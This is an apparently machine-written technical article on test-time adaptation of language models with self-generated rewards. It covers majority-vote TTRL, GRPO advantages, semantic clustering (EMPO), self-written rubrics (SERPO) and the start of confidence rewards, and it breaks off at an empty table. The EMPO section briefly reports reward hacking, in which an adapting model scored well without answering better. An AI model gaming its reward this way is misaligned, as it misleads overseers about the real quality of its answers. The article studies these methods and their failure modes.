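# Test-Time Adaptation of Language Models with Self-Generated Rewards

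## What it means to adapt a language model at test time

Test-time adaptation of a language model means changing the model's weights after deployment, using only the unlabelled questions that people put to it. The best-known method comes from *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights that Alibaba had trained for mathematics. The model received the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, without the answers. It produced many solutions to each problem. A program rewarded the solutions whose final answer matched the most common one, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the weights to make such solutions more likely. After 80 training episodes, the model's average share of correct answers on the same problems had risen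 from 12.9% to 40.2%.

Developers usually freeze a model's weights before release. A frozen model can still give better answers if it uses more computation on each question, for instance by sampling many solutions and taking a vote. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this test-time scaling and distinguishes it from methods that change the model's state. Adaptation like that in the AIME example combines the two by using extra computation to take a vote and then using the result to update the weights.

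### Rollouts, answers and scores

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, and reinforcement-learning researchers call $\pi_\theta$ the policy. A rollout is one complete response sampled from this distribution, including its reasoning and final answer. Raising a setting called temperature makes rollouts more varied by shifting probability from the most likely tokens to less likely ones.

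Most benchmarks score only the final answer, which a program extracts from the rollout, often from a box that the prompt asks for. AIME suits this well because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. On other benchmarks, the program has to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer. A rollout that hits its length limit before reaching a conclusion has no answer to extract. Different rollouts can end in the same answer, so the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the rollouts that end in it.

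Two scores recur throughout this literature. The first, pass@1, is the average share of single sampled answers that are correct. With $k$ samples per question, and $p_i$ equal to 1 for a correct sample and 0 for a wrong one, it is

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

averaged over the questions. Zuo and colleagues used 16 samples per question in their main experiments. The other score, maj@k, is the share of questions on which the most frequent of $k$ sampled answers is correct. It goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which also proposed reading low agreement among samples as a sign of low confidence.

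Suppose a model produces eight rollouts for a problem whose answer is 204. Three end in 204, two in 113, and the other three in three different numbers. Pass@1 is 37.5%, but the majority vote returns 204, so maj@8 is 100%. If the correct answer were 113, pass@1 would be 25% and maj@8 would be 0%. Voting therefore helps when wrong answers are spread across many values and hurts when they concentrate on one. The winning answer can also change from one batch of samples to the next. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this sampling noise from the error that occurs when the model's most probable answer is wrong. Drawing more samples reduces the noise but cannot show that the most probable answer is wrong.

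### Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score well and lowers the probability of those that score badly. For mathematics, the score usually comes from an answer key. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the standard definition, in which the reward is 1 if the extracted answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Test-time adaptation uses the same method but replaces the score based on the answer key with a self-generated reward, which is computed only from the model's own outputs or probabilities.

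The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model samples a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

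In the example above, three rollouts earn a reward of 1 and five earn 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each rewarded rollout gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each of the others about −0.77. The calculation is the same whether the rewards came from an answer key or a vote. If 204 won the vote but the true answer was 113, the update reinforces 204 as strongly as if it were correct.

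When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the question contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation also creates a bias towards questions with little variation in correctness. If only one rollout in a group of eight is rewarded, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, whereas if four are rewarded, each of those four gets +1.

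GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to each of its tokens. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability of token $t$ in rollout $i$ under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that generated the rollout. The algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

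The clipping removes any benefit from pushing a token's probability much further than a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ in one round. The last term is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the current policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically a copy of the model from before the training:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

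The KL divergence between $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is zero when the two policies agree. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it token by token as $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - \log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta) - 1$, which is never negative. The paper sets the weight $\beta$ to 0.04 and samples 64 rollouts per question.

Later work treats the penalty in different ways. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) periodically replaces the reference policy with the latest policy, so the penalty limits how fast the model drifts more than how far. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) omits the penalty for simplicity and to save memory. Omitting it is fairly safe when an answer key catches wrong answers. But with a self-generated reward, the reference policy may be the only part of the objective that does not change with the model.

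### What counts as a distribution shift

Much of the interest in test-time adaptation comes from distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those in its training data. Surveys of the field classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and correct outputs $y$ has changed. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking them to outputs, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driving model trained in clear weather and then used in fog. In label shift, the mix of correct outputs changes, as when a medical classifier is moved to a region where more people are ill. In concept shift, the rule linking inputs to outputs changes.

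For language models on reasoning tasks a coarser division by content is more useful.

| Form of shift | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | From school arithmetic to olympiad problems | The subject is familiar, but correct answers become rare among the rollouts |
| New subject | From mathematics to graduate chemistry | The model may lack facts that further sampling cannot supply |
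| New language or modality | From English text to Swahili, or to diagrams | The reasoning may carry over while the reading of the question fails |
| Unfamiliar answer format | From a boxed number to a multiple-choice letter | The model may reach the right answer and still lose the mark at extraction |

The first three are mostly covariate shifts, because the truth about a chemistry question does not depend on what the model saw in training. A new answer format is closer to a concept shift, since the same question now requires a different string. Real cases often mix several forms. Researchers have studied some forms more than others. *Learning from Another Angle* (2026), which adapts models that take images as well as text, describes test-time training for such models as largely underexplored.

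It is harder to establish that a distribution shift exists for language models than for image classifiers. Vision researchers usually create the shift themselves. The benchmark CIFAR-10-C, for instance, applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to a test set of clean images, and anyone can check that the training images were clean. Developers of language models seldom publish their full pretraining data, and they collect it as broadly as they can. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) described the common practice in vision as widening the training distribution until it "hopefully contains" the test distribution. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a chemistry problem or a question in Swahili lies outside a language model's pretraining data.

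Indirect evidence does not settle the matter either. A new exam has new questions, but the web holds decades of earlier ones in the same style, and the new ones may also have leaked into the training data. Low accuracy may only mean that a familiar kind of question is difficult. A gain after adaptation is also ambiguous. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) argue that strong benchmark results can reflect familiarity with the task more than capability, and they use test-time reinforcement learning to even out that familiarity before comparing models. Part of what looks like adaptation to a new domain could therefore be practice with the conventions of a test.

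The phrase "out of distribution" also has a narrower use. Zuo and colleagues apply it to their own results when the model was adapted on one benchmark and tested on another. Both benchmarks may still be well within the model's pretraining distribution.

For these reasons, a definition of test-time adaptation that required a distribution shift would be hard to apply to language models. Niu and colleagues, however, use the term mainly for robustness under shift. They call the wider practice test-time learning, which they define to include cases where the training and test distributions are the same. Under their definitions, the AIME experiment could count as test-time adaptation or only as test-time learning.

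### From rotated images to majority answers

The idea of learning from unlabelled test inputs developed in image recognition. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network both to recognise the object in a picture and to predict whether the picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The rotation task needs no human labels. For each new test image, the network took ten gradient steps on this task, using altered copies of that image, before naming the object. Accuracy rose on images with noise, blur and other corruptions, and did not fall on clean ones. The researchers also showed that, for a simple convex model, the gradients of the two tasks must correlate for the method to work, so that a step that improves the rotation guess tends to improve recognition too. Self-generated rewards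 for language models have a similar requirement, that higher rewards usually come with better answers.

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) removed the need for a second task, and so the need to prepare the model during training. It makes the network's predictions on test images more confident by lowering their entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. It changes only the scales and offsets in the normalisation layers, which make up less than 1% of the weights. On ImageNet-C, a large benchmark of corrupted photographs, it reduced the error to 44.0%, compared with 50.2% for a leading method that trains on adversarial noise in advance.

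The main worry about the approach, already present in the same work, is that a network can minimise the entropy of a single prediction by putting all its probability on the class it currently favours, right or wrong. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by optimising shared parameters over batches of images, but this does not always work. Adapting a model trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

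For language models, the direct predecessor is *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022). They sampled 32 chains of reasoning for each question with PaLM, a Google model of 540 billion weights, and took the majority answer as a pseudo-label, an answer treated as correct in training without verification. They then fine-tuned the model on the chains that reached that answer. Majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. The method worked because, on these questions, answers with many supporting chains were usually right, while wrong majority answers tended to have few supporting chains and so added little noise.

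This was self-training on unlabelled data, but not test-time adaptation, because it trained the model on questions from training sets and tested it on separate evaluation questions. The technique is still used for ordinary training. *Better, Faster* (2026) uses it when true answers are missing and reports an average gain of 6.14%, slightly less than with the true answers.

TTRL, the method in the AIME example, takes the vote on the test questions themselves. Huang and colleagues collected their majority answers before fine-tuning began, but TTRL repeats the vote as the weights change, so its pseudo-labels can get better or worse with the model. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, isolated the harmful feedback in a related setting without rewards, where models learned to predict text they had just generated. Over streams of 128,000 tokens,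 the models became worse at predicting independent human writing. When a frozen model generated the text instead, more than 98% of the damage disappeared for the two smaller model sizes (125 and 760 million weights).

### Three protocols for adapting and scoring

Adaptation experiments differ in how much of the test set the model sees before its answers are scored, so results from different setups are hard to compare.

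In the AIME experiment, the model was trained on the whole unlabelled test set and then scored on the same questions. Zuo and colleagues did this separately for each benchmark. Statisticians call this setup transductive because the aim is to do well on these particular questions, which are available in advance. An ordinary evaluation fixes the weights before the model is given any test question, so the score estimates performance on other questions of the same kind. The score of 40.2% after adaptation on the AIME problems is not a reliable estimate of performance on next year's paper, and a leaderboard that lists it beside scores from frozen models should note the difference.

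Test-time adaptation also differs from training on the test answers. Zuo and colleagues ran that experiment too, as an upper reference point, and labelled it "leakage" because the true answers supply the reward. TTRL uses the answer key only for the final scoring, so it could be applied to an exam that nobody has marked yet. The experimenter can still use the labels indirectly. Some runs on AIME 2024 failed with a different temperature or batch size, and anyone who chooses such settings, or when to stop training, by checking true accuracy is using the answer key.

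A stream is closer to how deployed systems receive their inputs. Questions arrive in order, the model has to answer each one or each small batch promptly, and what it learns can help only with later questions. The online version of Tent updates the model after predicting on each batch, so a batch benefits from earlier batches but not from itself. Wang and colleagues also ran Tent offline, updating on all the images before predicting, and the error on ImageNet-C fell from 44.0% to 42.3%. The difference gives a rough idea of how much it helps to see the whole test set in advance, at least for images.

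Maharana and colleagues define a stricter version of the stream, in which the distribution changes at unmarked points and the model may not revisit old data or return to its original weights. In another variant, *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (Bang, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) lets the system request a few true labels, but only after it has committed to a prediction, so each label can help only with later inputs. Zuo and colleagues left streams to future work.

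The third protocol adapts to one question at a time and then discards the update. Sun and colleagues did this in their standard version and kept the updated weights only in their online variant. Resetting limits the damage from a bad update to one answer, but the model must adapt from scratch for each question and keeps nothing it learned from earlier ones. This protocol makes most sense for a single, very important problem. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, study hard target problems of this sort, for which nobody has a program to check solutions. On difficult programming tasks, their self-play method raised average accuracy over eight samples by 35 percentage points without such a program. The gains vanished where the original model almost never produced a correct solution.

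### Neighbouring methods that use other signals

Several methods with similar names also change a model's weights at test time but do not rely on self-generated rewards. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) temporarily updated a model's weights using the solved examples that accompany each task. They tested this on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles that each come with a few solved examples. These examples provide labels for training, although the puzzle to be solved has none. An eight-billion-parameter model reached 53.0% on the public validation set.

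*Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) trains the model, without labels, to better predict the text of incoming questions, that is, to lower its perplexity on them. The rationale is that perplexity on questions and on answers tends to fall together. This fits the definition of test-time adaptation, but the training signal uses neither sampled answers nor rewards. "Test-time training" has yet another meaning in work on model architecture such as *Test-Time Training Done Right*. There, part of the network, called fast weights, changes as the model reads and serves as a short-term memory of the current text.

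The newest related method does not use gradients. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a limited number of trial runs, and let it write code that edits the weights directly. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points. Smaller models in the same family did badly, and the one with nine billion weights submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Unlike a model that learns from its own votes, a model using this method has its practice answers checked against the correct ones, so an edit that only made it more confident in a wrong answer would not raise its practice score.

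## Rewarding answers that agree with the majority

To turn ordinary reinforcement learning into TTRL, Zuo and colleagues had to change only the reward function. One round on a question $x$ has six steps:

1. The current model samples $N$ rollouts.
2. A program extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each rollout.
3. The program counts the answers and takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label.
4. Each rollout earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
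5. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages and updates the weights.
6. When the question comes up again, the changed model samples new rollouts and the program takes a new vote.

In symbols, the pseudo-label and the reward are

$$\hat{a}(x) = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}(x)]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

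The "majority" answer is the most frequent one, even if it falls far short of half the votes. Zuo and colleagues report that on AIME 2024, the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the untrained model's answers. In their pseudo-code, a tie goes to whichever answer came up first. An implementation also has to exclude rollouts without an answer from the count. Otherwise, "no answer" could win the vote on a hard question, and the update would reward the model for failing to finish.

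### One update, worked through

Suppose five of the model's eight rollouts end in 204 and the other three end in other numbers. The mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.625 \times 0.375} \approx 0.484$. Each of the five agreeing rollouts gets an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484, or about +0.77. Each of the other three gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484, or about −1.29.

GRPO then makes the tokens in the five rollouts more likely and the tokens in the other three less likely. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a rollout that reached 204 through two errors that cancel out gets the same +0.77 advantage as a sound solution. The eight advantages add up to zero, so their effects roughly cancel on any text that all the rollouts share, such as a restatement of the problem, and the update mainly changes the probabilities of tokens where the rollouts differ.

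More generally, if a share $p$ of the group agrees with the pseudo-label, the agreeing rollouts get $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and the others get $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. For groups of eight this gives:

| Rollouts that match the pseudo-label | Advantage of each match | Advantage of each other rollout | Sum of positive advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 3.87 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 3.87 |
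| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

A unanimous group produces no gradient from the reward, so the model learns from questions on which its answers disagree. A typical benchmark contains both kinds of question. When Wang and colleagues sampled 32 rollouts for each of 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), the answers ranged from nearly unanimous to badly fragmented.

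Questions drop out of training as the model answers them more consistently. If the model has settled on a wrong answer by then, only updates from other questions can change it.

Another weakness is that TTRL sets no minimum level of agreement. If all eight answers differ, as in the first row of the table, the tie-break picks one arbitrarily and the update pushes hard towards it. Over many rounds, these pushes may cancel out, or one may give an arbitrary answer the small lead it needs to win later votes.

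### Settings and failed runs

Zuo and colleagues used the following settings in their main experiments.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Rollouts for the vote | 64 per question |
| Rollouts for the update | 32 of those 64 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.6, or 1.0 for Qwen2.5-Math and for models already trained to reason at length |
| Peak learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-7}$, with a cosine schedule |
| Maximum rollout length | 3,072 tokens, or 32,768 for the long-reasoning models |
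| Passes over the test set | 10 for MATH-500, 30 for AMC, 80 for AIME 2024 |

Voting with 64 rollouts and training on 32 gives a steadier pseudo-label than voting with 32, and takes less compute than training on all 64. Smaller test sets get more passes to make up for their size. Counting repeats, training covers 2,400 questions in 80 passes over the 30 AIME problems, 2,490 in 30 passes over AMC, and 5,000 in 10 passes over MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

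Zuo and colleagues got similar results when they ran the AIME experiment three times with a preview version of the code. They scored the most likely response to each problem. Two runs reached 43.3% and one reached 46.7%, a difference of one problem.

The choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm also made little difference. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Math had similar accuracy curves with GRPO and two alternatives, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and PRIME. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and uses its predictions as the baseline, instead of the group's mean that GRPO uses. PRIME adds rewards for intermediate parts of a solution. The similar curves suggest that the gains come more from the vote than from the details of GRPO, though the comparison covers only one small model and one benchmark.

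Other settings mattered much more. In the AIME runs that failed because of an unsuitable temperature or batch size, the model's entropy stayed high throughout training, meaning it never settled on particular answers. The researchers recommend a temperature of 1.0 rather than 0.6 for hard benchmarks, because the model then explores more, and they advise more passes over small, difficult datasets.

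In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) varied the settings more systematically. They used majority-vote rewards to train a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights on about 17,000 mathematics problems, so their results apply more to long training runs than to adaptation to a small test set. The main danger in such runs is collapse, a lasting fall in accuracy while the self-generated reward stays high or rises.

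- Temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8 made the model commit early, sometimes to wrong answers. At 1.2 training stayed stable for longer but reached a lower peak, and 1.0 worked best.
- The program collected rollouts for 64 questions at a time. A single update on all 64 was the most stable choice. Splitting them into 64 separate updates caused collapse within 20 steps, because the later updates relied on votes that an earlier version of the model had cast.
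- With 32 rollouts per question, training collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With eight or fewer it lasted the full pass. A larger group makes the vote more reliable but also strengthens the push towards the winner.
- A KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training more erratic.

TTRL's 32 training rollouts may therefore suit short runs on small test sets better than long runs on large ones.

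### Fine-tuning and preference pairs from the same votes

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* proposed fine-tuning on majority answers, and Huang and colleagues carried it out. Unlike TTRL, this method uses fixed pseudo-labels and trains the model to imitate the rollouts that reach the majority answer without penalizing the others. When all rollouts for a question agree, they add nothing to a GRPO update but still serve as fine-tuning examples. Much of the fine-tuning can therefore go to questions that the model already answers consistently.

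Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, measured what the losing answers are worth. For each question they sampled eight responses and paired one with the most common answer, $y^+$, with one with the least common answer, $y^-$. They then trained the model with a weighted form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one:

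$$\mathcal{L} = -w(x)\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The weight $w(x)$ is the gap in votes between the two answers divided by the number of responses. If the answers to a question get five, two and one votes, the weight is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. A second term in the full loss raises the probability of the preferred response directly. Unlike TTRL, the method discards questions whose most common answer gets too few votes. On GSM8K, that answer needed at least half of the votes in the first round and 70% in the second.

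The researchers compared this method with fine-tuning on majority answers, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Both methods trained on questions from the GSM8K training set and were tested on separate questions. After one round, fine-tuning had raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.5%, while preference pairs, which also use the losing responses, had raised it to 61.0%. Pairs built from the true answers gave 61.4%, so majority votes worked almost as well as true answers on these easy questions.

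Preference pairs have the same problem as GRPO with unanimous groups. As the model became more consistent, Prasad and colleagues had trouble finding responses to reject, so they sampled eight more at a temperature of 1.2 to get some disagreement.

They also rebuilt their pairs only once, between two rounds of training. Wang and colleagues instead took a new vote before every update, as TTRL does, and trained on eight preference pairs per question. One version of their method picked the winner by plain vote count, though it also adjusted each update to the strength of the vote. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, that version reached 44.6% on AMC and 71.4% on MATH-500, compared with 44.8% and 70.9% for TTRL. In this comparison, preference pairs had no clear advantage over GRPO when both methods used fresh votes and learned from the losing answers.

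### What a vote requires of an answer

All of these methods need a program that recognises when two answers are the same, and its mistakes carry over into the reward. Suppose the correct answer is one half, and of eight rollouts, two answer 1/2, two answer 0.5, three answer 2, and one answers 7. If the program treats 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, one half wins with four votes. If it compares the answers as strings of characters, 2 wins with three votes, and the update then makes all four correct rollouts less likely.

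Longer answers are harder to match even when the format is strict. Prasad and colleagues also trained on logic puzzles whose answer is a table of houses and their features. Two responses counted as agreeing only if every cell matched. This seldom happened, so the researchers had to double the number of responses to 16 and, in the first round, accept winning answers with only two votes.

He and colleagues point out that many general tasks, such as mathematical proofs, lack any suitable rule for comparing answers. Two correct proofs of a theorem may use different lemmas and share hardly a sentence, while a flawed proof may differ from a correct one in a single line. The only short answer to extract from a proof is its conclusion, which the question already states, so every rollout would agree. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed any question containing the words "prove" or "proof" from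 the free-form questions they collected for a similar method in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*. A formal proof checker could supply a reward, but it would be an external verifier, which does not depend on the model's beliefs.

Essays pose a related problem. No two rollouts will match word for word, and a vote on each essay's main thesis would reward the most common opinion regardless of how well the essay argues for it. The same problem arises with practical advice. *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2026) gives the example of two medical responses that recommend the same action but differ in their warnings and in when they tell the patient to seek further help. A vote on the recommendation would treat them as equal, and if most responses left out the same warning, it would reward the omission.

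Multiple-choice questions are at the opposite extreme, because the chosen letter is easy to extract but agreement is weak evidence of knowledge. If a model guesses at random among four options, at least three of its eight rollouts will agree 96% of the time. If it guesses among the 1,000 possible AIME answers, at least two will agree less than 3% of the time. Three matching answers out of eight are therefore informative on AIME but almost meaningless on a four-option test. Real models do not guess uniformly, and one that favours a particular letter when unsure would produce a stable majority without knowing the answer. In the main experiments of Zuo and colleagues, the changes were smallest on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. They ranged from −1.4 to +4.9 points across six models. The questions also demand specialist knowledge, so the format is probably only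 part of the reason.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Entropy-minimized policy optimization (EMPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, replaces exact matching with a judgement about meaning. The program starts a cluster with the first rollout and compares each later rollout with one member of every existing cluster. A rollout that matches joins the cluster, and one that matches none starts a new cluster. The reward is the share of the $G$ rollouts that fall into the same cluster:

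$$r_i = \frac{|c(y_i)|}{G}$$

where $|c(y_i)|$ is the size of the cluster that contains rollout $y_i$.

EMPO's vote is softer than TTRL's because each answer's reward is its cluster's share of the rollouts. If eight rollouts form clusters of five, two and one, the rewards are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and GRPO's advantages are about +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68. EMPO thus penalises the two runner-up answers less than the isolated one, whereas TTRL would give all three about −1.29 and the five in the majority about +0.77.

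EMPO also trains only on questions whose semantic entropy lies between two thresholds. Semantic entropy measures disagreement among the rollouts and is defined as $H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of rollouts in cluster $j$. In the example $H$ is 0.90, on a scale from 0 for a unanimous group to 2.08 for eight different answers. The upper threshold removes the scattered groups on which TTRL would push towards an arbitrary answer, and the lower one is meant to prevent overconfidence.

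For mathematics, text-matching rules were enough to form the clusters. For questions in subjects such as physics and economics, the researchers used a separate language model with 1.5 billion weights to compare the final answers. The quality of this comparison was critical. Training with an earlier, smaller comparison model led to frequent reward hacking, in which the adapting model found ways to score well without answering better. Zhang and colleagues argue that the comparison model supplies no supervision on the task, since it judges only whether two answers are the same. But others had fine-tuned it with supervision to check answers against a key, so the reward no longer comes from the adapting model alone.

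The researchers trained on questions separate from the test set, so their results do not measure test-time adaptation. Training raised the accuracy of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, from 32.1% to 50.1%. Without this training, the model reached 46.8% when shown five worked examples, so much of the gain may have come from learning how to respond to the test.

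EMPO extends voting to answers that people can word in different ways, but these answers are still short. The comparison model compares only the final answers, not the reasoning. The researchers also excluded free-form training questions whose reference answers were longer than 128 characters, so the training data contained nothing like an essay or a page of medical advice.

### Scoring open-ended answers with self-written rubrics

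Longer answers need a reward that gives partial credit. In *SERPO*, Wang and colleagues first tried two ways of extending majority voting to these answers, both using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. In the response vote, the judge summarised each response's main recommendation in at most 15 words. A program then grouped summaries with similar wording and rewarded the responses in the largest group. In the claim consensus, the judge broke each response into separate claims and checked which responses supported each claim. Claims supported by at least half of the 16 sampled responses formed the consensus, and each response's reward was the fraction of those claims it covered.

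Claim consensus did much better than the response vote, but it still rewards popularity. A warning that appears in only three of the 16 responses receives no reward, however important it is. The reward also rises when a response covers more of the popular claims, and extra claims carry no penalty, so the method favors longer responses. Response length grew by 79% to 120% over training with the two voting methods.

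SERPO, short for self-evolving rubric policy optimization, scores answers against a rubric instead of using a majority vote. For each question, a frozen copy of the original model writes a rubric of up to eight criteria, each describing a quality that a good answer should have or a fault that it should avoid. A second frozen copy judges each of eight rollouts on every criterion. Each rollout's reward is a weighted average of its judgements, which GRPO uses as usual.

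Simple pass-or-fail judgements would often give several responses the same score. Such ties weaken the update, just as unanimous votes do in TTRL. SERPO therefore uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two possible verdicts. If $\ell_T$ and $\ell_F$ are the log-probabilities of "true" and "false", the score for a criterion is

$$q = \frac{e^{\ell_T}}{e^{\ell_T} + e^{\ell_F}}$$

A response that clearly meets a criterion can then score 0.95 and a borderline one 0.6, where a hard verdict would pass both.

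The rubric changes during training. On each visit to a question, the program stores one good, one middling and one bad response with well-separated scores. On every third visit, the rubric writer receives the stored responses and proposes new criteria to explain their differences. The program gives more weight to criteria whose scores vary across the stored responses and rank them in the expected order, and it deletes criteria that repeatedly fail to do so.

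Wang and colleagues tested the methods on HealthBench, which consists of health conversations, and on ResearchQA, which consists of scholarly questions from 75 fields. GPT-5.1 graded the final responses with the official rubrics, which the adapting model never saw. The scores for a Qwen3 model with four billion weights were:

| Reward during adaptation | HealthBench | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.3 | 57.3 |
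| Response vote | 34.3 | 57.9 |
| Claim consensus | 43.7 | 69.4 |
| SERPO | 49.8 | 77.6 |
| Stronger external judge with the official rubric | 56.1 | 82.7 |

Three changes to SERPO each lowered its HealthBench score. Using hard verdicts lowered it to 46.7, and keeping the first rubric throughout lowered it to 43.5. Without rubric updates, responses also grew to 2.29 times their original length, compared with 1.38 times for the full method, so length alone does not explain SERPO's higher score. Training the judge along with the model lowered the score to 43.2, which supports keeping at least one part of the reward fixed.

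Even so, SERPO has no independent check on quality during adaptation. It ranks the stored responses using the current rubric, then keeps the criteria that agree with that ranking. An early bias in the rubric can therefore favor criteria that preserve it. The researchers acknowledge that the rubric writer and the judge may inherit the original model's biases. Gaps in its knowledge are likely to carry over too. If the original model does not know that two drugs interact, its rubric is unlikely to require a warning, and its judge is unlikely to detect that the warning is missing.

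## Rewarding confident answers

Most confidence rewards rise as the model's token probabilities become more concentrated, and the model already computes these probabilities as it writes. Unlike TTRL, these rewards don't need short final answers that can be counted, and unlike SERPO, they don't need a judge to apply a rubric. A program can therefore score a proof or an essay as easily as a numerical answer. The scores also differ between rollouts that reach the same answer, so the model can learn even when all the rollouts in a group agree, which it can't do in TTRL.

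Three methods from May 2025 started this line of work. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced RENT, which rewards low entropy in the model's token distributions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar method called EM-RL. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which uses a different measure called self-certainty. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that such methods change the source of the reward and are not new reinforcement-learning algorithms.

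### Formulas for confidence

Let $p_t(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, $y_t$ the token the model actually sampled there, $T$ the number of tokens in the response, and $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary, typically around 100,000 or more. The entropy at position $t$ is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

It is 0 when one token has all the probability and $\log V$ when all tokens are equally likely. The table also includes RLSC and RLSF, two methods from He and colleagues' overview of confidence rewards.

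| Reward | Formula | What raises it | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
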